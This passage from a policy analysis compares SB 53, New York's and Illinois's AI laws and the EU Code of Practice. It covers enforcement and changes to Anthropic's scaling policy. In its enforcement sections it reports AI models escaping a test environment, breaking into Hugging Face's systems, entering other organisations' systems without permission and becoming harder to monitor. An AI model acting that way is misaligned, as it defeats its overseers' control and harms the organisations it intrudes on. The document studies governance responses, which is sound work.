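Anthropic had endorsed the bill by September. In its letter, it favoured disclosure rules over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and said that SB 53 would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Anthropic was endorsing the narrower version of the bill, since the letter mentions the confidential summaries of internal risk assessments that replaced published assessments in the later amendments.

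OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, as Fortune (2026) reports. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups said they would oppose the bill unless the legislature changed it further. They argued that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and quoted the working group's warning against such thresholds. They also wanted developers to have 60 days to correct violations before any fine. The legislature kept the threshold and did not grant the 60 days. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

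Opponents therefore had more visible success in removing provisions than in adding them. But developers had already contributed the law's central idea. According to SB 53's opening findings, major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, though some did not report enough. The legislature made that practice a duty and chose the topics the frameworks must cover, and each company now writes its own rules. SB 53 has no committee like ACGIH's to choose the thresholds.

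CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's rules, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. It found that modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while the heaviest approaches failed. CSIS does not attribute this only to lobbying, and thinks public rules and company practice developed together. The same small group of companies, academics and campaigners took part in many of the discussions.

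The finding depends on very few cases. Of the six bills, three had become law by mid-2026, two were still under discussion, and only SB 1047 had clearly failed. SB 53 and New York's law both lost their audit requirements during drafting, which gives the finding more support. But Illinois then passed a law with mandatory audits, which suggests that a somewhat heavier approach can succeed.

### Is it enough to hold companies to their own promises?

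Supporters of SB 53 argue that it makes a safety framework much harder to abandon. When frameworks were voluntary, a company could ignore its commitments or drop them without explanation. A large frontier developer that ignores its framework now risks a fine, and employees who work on catastrophic risks have legal protection if they report it. If the developer weakens its framework, it must publish a justification. Anthropic argued in its letter that without such a law, competition would give developers more and more reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

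One objection to SB 53 is that it enforces only what companies choose to promise. The state cannot reject a framework because its thresholds are too high or a justification because it is unconvincing. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told legislators that the requirements were minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily. It was trying to reassure them about the cost of complying, but this also means that the law required little new protection from developers that already had good practices.

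It is also uncertain how much those practices protect anyone. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety campaign group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. These results predate SB 53 taking effect, so they do not show whether the law works, but they suggest that a law based on existing practice started from a low level.

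SB 53's effect depends largely on how developers respond to competition. If a company would otherwise break a good framework in secret, the law lets the state punish it and makes it safer for employees to expose the violation. A company that would rather rewrite its framework only has to publish an explanation. That publicity might deter it, but only if customers, investors or legislators care about the explanation.

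### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that use the same computing and revenue thresholds.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to METR, it requires more detailed frameworks than California does and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with California's 15 days. The version the legislature first passed required independent audits and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The revised version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 dropped the audits and, according to CSIS, protections for whistleblowers. METR describes its fines as similar to California's.

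Illinois's SB 315 kept the audits, and from 2028 it requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must understand the safety of frontier models, have no financial interest in the developer and receive a fee that does not depend on the findings. The developer must provide the materials the auditor reasonably needs but can insist on precautions, such as showing documents only on its own premises. The audit report must explain any material departures from the requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

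METR points out that these audits check procedure, not whether the models are safe. An auditor would report that Alder had released its model before the filters met the 99 percent standard. But the auditor could report no violation by Birch for releasing an equally dangerous model, because Birch had promised only a review by its managers. Audits would still make broken promises much easier to find, because an Illinois auditor can compare the framework with internal records. In California, outsiders have to rely mainly on what developers publish and employees disclose.

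### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation of a breach came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating at launch. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but applied the rating as a precaution because it could not rule this out.

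OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the release of any model rated "High". Some are meant to prevent misuse by people, and others to stop the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing a "High"-rated model without the second kind of safeguard.

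OpenAI disagreed, Fortune (2026) reported. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on long tasks. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model.

Under the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI violated it on the day it released the model if the safeguards were missing. Under OpenAI's reading, there was no violation unless the model also had long-range autonomy. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and OpenAI wrote both the framework and the clarification. The court could reasonably give the clarification less weight than the original wording, because OpenAI published it only when it released the model. Otherwise, a developer could reinterpret an inconvenient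 promise when it became relevant.

The audit clause that the legislature removed in 2025 would have addressed this problem by requiring auditors to identify any part of a framework that was too unclear for them to tell whether the developer had complied. The audits would not have begun until 2030, too late to prevent this dispute, but they would eventually have given developers a reason to fix ambiguous wording before someone accused them of violating it.

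### Enforcement so far

As of mid-November 2026, California does not appear to have announced any fines under SB 53, including for GPT-5.3-Codex. Its main legal action against an AI developer over catastrophic risks followed a more serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, connected to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

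OpenAI changed its position on SB 53 the following month, saying that the law should go further. One expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors and help repair its reputation after the attack.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the state was also monitoring whether the wider AI industry complied with California law. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards.

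Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The newspaper describes the suit as a public nuisance case under a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. It is unclear whether SB 53 is involved. A general law of this kind lets the state argue that OpenAI's conduct was unacceptable whatever it had promised in its framework, whereas a claim that OpenAI had broken its framework would depend on the framework's wording.

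It is also uncertain whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. The attack is not known to have killed or injured anyone or to have caused $1 billion in damage, which leaves only the category for models that deceive their developers. OpenAI has said that the attack showed AI agents could "work around technical controls", but the state would also have to show deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft would have required a report for a loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property.

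## Who wrote the EU Code of Practice, and what does it require?

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, wrote the Code of Practice. AI developers commented on the drafts, and parts of the final text resemble safety frameworks that developers had already published. A company that signs the Code decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must set that level in advance and justify it to the Commission's AI Office. It must usually also have outside experts test the model.

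### The drafting process

The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not explain in detail how. According to Prović's *From Code to Compliance* (2025), the Act is deliberately broad so that new technology does not make it obsolete. European standards bodies would normally supply the details, but that can take years, and the EU needed something faster because the duties for general-purpose models were due to start on 2 August 2025.

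Thirteen experts led the drafting over eleven months. More than 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments commented in workshops and in writing over four rounds. Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office, which organised the process, so she is not a neutral judge of how well it worked.

The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last covers safety frameworks. Three chairs, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald, drafted that chapter with six vice-chairs, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. They say the text went through several rounds of feedback from AI companies,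 civil society and other experts, and that they faced difficult trade-offs and legal constraints.

The number of participants is a poor guide to who had the most influence. Companies that had already written and used safety frameworks could probably comment in more detail than a small campaign group, and the drafters needed to know which rules would work in practice.

At least one change between drafts weakened the Code. Earlier versions had provisions on whistleblowers, but Prović notes that the final text relies on an existing EU directive, which probably would not protect employees in the United States. The final chapter mentions not retaliating against staff who report risks to the authorities only as one example of a healthy company culture. It is unclear who wanted the stronger provisions removed. The chairs and vice-chairs may have been unhappy with the result, because in their statement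 they call whistleblower protection a legal gap and ask the AI Office to set up a reporting channel.

### Similarities to companies' own frameworks

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance group, compared the Code's third draft with what companies were already promising. Stelling, Yang and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, for passages relevant to each safety and security measure. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

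The study does not show that the companies wrote the Code. A passage can be relevant to a measure without promising the same thing. For example, a company might say that it sometimes consults outside experts, while the draft required independent testing. The companies and drafters also shared some sources. Prović says that the Code builds on earlier international agreements, including the Seoul commitments.

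The drafters also had a good reason to use existing practices, since a company can hardly call a rule impossible if five competitors already follow it. Stelling and colleagues were looking for such precedents, and they say their results do not show whether any company complies with the law. To show that companies wrote particular measures, someone would have to compare the companies' comments on one draft with the changes in the next.

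The third draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, and the final chapter has ten. The drafters could have merged some commitments without removing their contents, so the lower number does not show that they yielded to companies.

The similarities are still evidence of indirect influence. According to Prović, the framework the Code requires mirrors those that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already written, but is more specific. The Code even defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of the most advanced models accept as best. However, it often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. ACGIH's committee, by contrast, often seems to have set limits at levels that factories already met.

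The Code also went further than any single company had. Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the Code, reported in AI Frontiers in July 2025 that no company's framework fully covered the four risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic's did not address harmful manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as much more rigorous than current practice and said that almost no company had defined how much risk was acceptable. These assessments are compatible with the Oxford study, because most of the measures can have precedents even if no company follows all of them.

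The heads of 46 technology companies asked the EU to delay the duties for general-purpose models by two years, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported the Code. The request for a delay suggests that industry as a whole did not get what it wanted, but individual companies may have influenced particular measures.

### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

The AI Act calls a company that puts a model on the EU market a provider. Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. They must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which CSET lists:

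- evaluate the model to identify systemic risks;
- assess and reduce those risks;
- track and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Prović estimated in July 2025 that about 33 models were above this level. The chairs and vice-chairs had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 providers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one company can have several models. Still, the drafters worried that hundreds of models would soon exceed the threshold, and they urged the Commission to update it or make it easier for providers to show that a model does not have systemic risk.

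Article 56 provides for codes of practice. A provider can show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55 by following the Code or a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that the Commission has recognised. If it follows neither, it must show that it has other adequate means of complying, which the Commission assesses.

Only a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume the provider complies with the parts of the law the standard covers. CSET and AI Frontiers both wrote that following the Code gives companies this presumption, but the Act does not provide for this. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) makes the more modest claim that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, consider the Code an "adequate" way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission also promises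 signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

In a dispute, a provider that met a harmonised standard would start with a legal presumption that it complied with the law. A signatory can offer its compliance with the Code as evidence, but the Commission can still ask whether it followed the Code and whether its risk assessment was good enough.

Companies that do not sign cannot ignore the Code either. Prović expects regulators to examine other methods of compliance more closely. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, concludes from the AI Office's first letters to companies that it expected them to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, the AI Office uses the Code as a standard even for companies that have not signed it.

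### What must a signatory do?

The safety and security chapter sets out a process that a signatory must complete before it releases a model with systemic risk:

1. Write a safety and security framework, and finalise it at least two weeks before release. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of the company's final approval.
2. Identify the model's systemic risks. These always include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
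3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity.
4. Compare the results with the criteria for acceptable risk in the framework.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
6. Send the AI Office a Model Report that explains the decision.

For each of the four compulsory risks, the framework must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The framework also describes the safeguards the company would need at each tier and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far.

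The provider must explain in detail in the Model Report why the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, because tests can miss a model's abilities and users may find ways around the safeguards. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions in which this reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office receives the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so it can check the provider's interpretation.

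The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a provider can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The provider must then send an interim report straight away, with its justification and any information about major changes in systemic risk. The AI Office may therefore not see the full test results until about three weeks after release.

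Independent evaluators must also test the model. They need relevant expertise and cannot depend on the provider financially. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. There are two exceptions:

- The provider can show that the model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier model.
- The provider searched early but could not find qualified evaluators, for example after a public call that was open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

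The earlier model in the first exception need not have gone through the Code's process if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. This resembles the treatment of old exposure limits in 1971, because an existing product can become a reference point without a new assessment. But a company's most capable new model would rarely qualify for the exception, because the new model cannot score higher than the earlier one on the relevant tests, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must also know the earlier model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

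After release, signatories must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories may therefore have to report a cyberattack even if nobody dies and the damage is well below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion.

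The public sees much less than the AI Office does. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticised this because it prevents outsiders from properly examining companies' decisions. SB 53's duty to publish has no such condition.

### Which limits does the provider set?

The Code fixes much of the process but leaves the most important judgements about risk to the provider.

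| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the provider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Four compulsory risks, and a process for finding others | Which other systemic risks its model poses |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, with at least one not yet reached | Where each tier begins |
| Acceptable risk | The provider must justify its decision and leave a safety margin | How much risk is acceptable, and the size of the margin |
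| Risk estimates | They must cover probability and severity | Whether to use numbers or a description such as "moderate" |
| Safeguards against misuse | They must be appropriate and withstand attempts to get around them | Which safeguards to use |
| Security | A minimum type of attacker to defend against, and a list of protective measures | Stricter goals, or other measures that achieve the same objectives |
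| Outside evaluators | When the provider needs them, and what qualifications they must have | Which evaluators to choose |
| Incident reports | Contents and deadlines | How much detail is appropriate to the severity |

The security requirements most resemble a traditional technical rule. Providers must be able to resist attackers comparable to about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. The measures include encrypting stored model weights with at least 256-bit security. An inspector could check the encryption much more easily than whether a risk is "acceptable".

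If Birch signed the Code, the hypothetical developer could no longer promise only a review by its managers. It would need a measurable tier for help with biological weapons. It might decide that extra safeguards are necessary once its model helps 30 percent of beginners complete a difficult laboratory task. Alder, the more cautious developer, might choose 15 percent. The Code does not specify a figure, so the two companies could still treat equally dangerous models differently. But Birch would have to explain its choice to a regulator and have outsiders test the model, unless an exception applied.

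CSET is probably too optimistic in thinking that defining the tiers in advance stops companies from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release, because the Code allows providers to update their frameworks. Providers must record how and why they made each change and give the AI Office the new version, which at least makes it difficult to move a tier unnoticed.

In aviation, a regulator sets the acceptable level of risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to AI Frontiers. Papadatos wants future AI rules to set explicit limits too, but accepts that this is hard while methods for measuring AI risks are still new.

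### Can the AI Office reject a provider's judgement?

A provider does not need the AI Office's approval before it releases a model, but the AI Office can challenge the decision later. The Code gives it some grounds for doing so by requiring "appropriate" tiers and defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company therefore cannot defend a tier merely by saying it considered the tier appropriate. California has no comparable power under SB 53.

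The Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and other evidence of compliance. If this information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Office can also demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

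The maximum fine for inadequate safety precautions is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. AI Frontiers nevertheless doubted that the fines would deter developers whose spending far exceeded their revenue.

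The Commission could most easily act against a provider that had skipped an evaluation or failed to define a tier. It would find it harder to argue that a tier was too high, since neither the Act nor the Code specifies how much risk is acceptable. The Commission would have to show that the provider's reasoning was inadequate, probably with evidence from its own tests.

It would also need enough experts to do that. The chairs and vice-chairs recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. In summer 2026 the AI Office was adding 38 people, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, an Associated Press report published by KIRO 7. The Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself.

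In November 2026, three non-profit organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders about enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their argument that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results.

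### Who has signed?

By August 2026, the European Commission had listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of the smaller signatories may never need the safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

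Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and neither Meta nor DeepSeek was on the list of signatories a year later. If Meta puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it still has the same four duties as OpenAI, but it must convince the Commission that it meets them by some means other than the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until a year later, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). When enforcement began, the Commission opened a confidential reporting tool for whistleblowers, as the chairs and vice-chairs had recommended.

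The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, probably because the Commission announced the requests that weekend. The AI Office asked more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data about the missing summaries and about copyright. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitored models after release.

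These requests came after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and after Anthropic revealed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported on 1 September that the Commission would not name the companies it had contacted. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them.

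The following month, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that all the companies had answered and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk says the Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

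Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but Virkkunen said the office still lacked a complete picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the office had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes seemed not to know what their agents were doing. The Code's reporting rules have a weakness here, because the deadlines begin only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. A company that monitors its models badly may report an attack weeks after it happened and still meet the deadline.

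Some news reports described the requests as an investigation, but Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that an investigation could follow. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal investigation or a fine against a provider over the safety of a general-purpose model.

It is also disputed whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, a question Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. Some legal experts argue that the Act applies only to models already on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official interpreted the Act more broadly, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission would not enforce the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model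 escaped and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face.

The Code gives the Commission some support, because signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code is only a way to comply with the Act, so it cannot extend the Act to models the law does not cover. If the narrower interpretation is correct, the Commission may be unable to punish a company for an attack by an unreleased model, even if the company ignored its own framework.

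## Could the AI rules go out of date or be weakened?

OSHA's limits went out of date because changing one took years. An AI developer can rewrite its safety framework at any time, so the more immediate risk is that it will loosen the framework and then lawfully follow the looser version. SB 53 and the Code of Practice, including their definitions of which companies they cover, are harder to change and could go out of date as the exposure limits did.

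| Rule | Who can change it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Framework under SB 53 | The developer | Publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days |
| Framework under the EU Code | The developer | Records its reasons and sends the new version to the AI Office |
| SB 53, including who it covers | California's legislature and governor | Pass and sign a new bill |
| Code of Practice | The AI Office, by organising a review | No deadline in the AI Act |
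| EU computing threshold | The European Commission | Adopts a delegated act, which the Parliament or the member states can block |

### How Anthropic loosened its policy

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OSHA has taken more than six years, on average, to finish a health standard.

Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews of its risk assessments. Other revisions loosened the policy. In 2024, Anthropic admitted in its online change log that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. It said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, which is plausible, but an employer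 that misses an OSHA deadline cannot extend it on its own. In May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders.

The largest change came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

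The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes a narrower promise to delay a "highly capable" model, if necessary, when the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The original pledge was weaker than many people thought. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also note that version 3.0 weakened promises about the future without lowering any safeguard already in place. For example, Anthropic had committed to protecting the weights of more capable models against theft by governments, but version 3.0 made this a recommendation to the whole industry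 instead.

The timing of another change is harder to defend. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the duty to write the case, and kept only a higher threshold for automated research.

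Anthropic removed a requirement just as it was becoming likely to apply, whereas the companies that opposed a stricter benzene limit had to win in court to get a similar result. Anthropic did continue to analyse the danger. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports on its models.

### Did the changes affect the legal document?

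Dropping the pause pledge from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not seem, by itself, to have changed the company's legal duties under SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify dropping the pledge, though the company published a justification.

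In the same announcement, Anthropic said SB 53 would ensure that developers could not quietly abandon the transparency practices they already followed. Within two months, the company had dropped its best-known safety commitment, the pause pledge, and the law did not affect how it did so. Anthropic's statement was not false, because the pledge was a promise about conduct, not transparency, and the company abandoned it openly.

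The legal framework covers some risks that the voluntary policy no longer does. Anthropic described the framework as covering cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which version 3.0 of the policy left out. But the framework may be weaker in other ways. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised it for containing no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages the risks of internal use, but a developer can describe its approach without promising much.

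OpenAI's position may be different. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex assumed that OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, was the document SB 53 made binding. If that is correct, any material change OpenAI makes to the framework in response to the Hugging Face attack also changes the company's legal duties, and OpenAI must publish a justification. A revision should not excuse an earlier violation, because a court would normally judge OpenAI's conduct in July 2026 by the version in force at the time.

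SB 53 seems to allow a developer to act on a looser framework before explaining it. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer that promised filters blocking 99 percent of dangerous requests, lowers the figure to 90 percent on 1 March and releases its model the next day. It has until 31 March to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change. But Alder would struggle to hide the change until then, because the transparency report it must publish with the model has to include the steps it took to follow its framework.

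### What discourages loosening?

A published justification lets outsiders criticise a change, but it can also persuade them. Williams and Freund were quite negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying Anthropic's reasoning. They thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks by then, many of them modelled on Anthropic's.

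Anthropic's internal procedure is a modest safeguard against weakening the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the policy has become too weak.

In the EU, the AI Office can also challenge a looser framework, a power that no official in California has.

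Concern for its reputation did not stop Anthropic from making the February change. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that all AI companies' safety promises were worthless. But later in the year, Anthropic did more than its policy appeared to require. On 30 November it announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular safety problem.

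Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was pausing the release of its next AI model, less than two weeks after the company listed, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors did not obviously punish the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence. The episode also shows that a company can pause without having pledged to, but Anthropic is equally free to end a voluntary pause.

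### Updating SB 53 and the Code

An earlier draft of SB 53 allowed California's Attorney General to issue regulations adjusting which developers the law covered. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the legislature removed that power. Instead, from January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the evidence each year and submit a report recommending whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but only the legislature can change them.

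There is a reasonable case for this, because deciding which companies a law covers is a political choice and the Attorney General would have been choosing which companies he could sue. But legislators can ignore a report. In 1993 OSHA publicly admitted that many of its exposure limits were out of date, and most of those limits are still in force.

California can at least act faster than OSHA. Its legislature does not have to prove a significant risk or analyse every affected industry before it amends a statute, and SB 53 became law only a year after SB 1047 was vetoed. That speed could also help a company that wanted a weaker law.

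The EU Code can change without new legislation. The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice where appropriate, especially as technical standards emerge, but sets no deadline. In July 2025 Prović listed creating a way to update the Code among the office's remaining tasks. Signing is voluntary, so the drafters of a stricter version would have to consider that companies could reject it and show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

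Under the Act, providers can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is available. European standards bodies would normally write that standard. Prović warns that such bodies usually allow only limited public input and that their participation fees can exclude smaller organisations. Independent experts wrote the Code, so replacing it with a standard could give industry more control over the detailed rules. Industry may have had similar influence over the exposure limits that OSHA took from ANSI.

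A harmonised standard would also carry the presumption of compliance that the Code lacks. The Commission lists a particular edition of a standard, so listing one would be a form of fixed adoption. If the standards bodies took years to agree on a replacement, companies could keep relying on an outdated edition unless the Commission withdrew it from the list.

### Is the computing threshold already out of date?

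Both laws use the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough measure of how dangerous it might be. SB 53's threshold is 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25. A developer can calculate this figure before training ends, while measuring dangerous capabilities requires testing the model. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

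If training becomes g times more efficient each year, a model that needs C operations today will need C ÷ gᵗ operations after t years. Anthropic uses a threefold yearly improvement as an illustration in its policy. The table applies this to a model exactly at SB 53's threshold today.

| Years from now | Operations needed for the same capability | Above SB 53's threshold? | Above the EU's threshold? |
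|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes, narrowly |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

The actual rate may be higher or lower. At a threefold improvement, however, a company could match one of today's frontier models after a year without having to write a framework under SB 53. High revenue alone would not bring the company under the law, because a large frontier developer must exceed both the computing and revenue thresholds.

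The largest developers will probably stay above the thresholds if they keep using more computing power for new models. The Code's drafters already worried in 2025 that the lower EU threshold would soon cover too many models. Over time, a fixed threshold can cover many ordinary models while missing efficient ones that are more dangerous.

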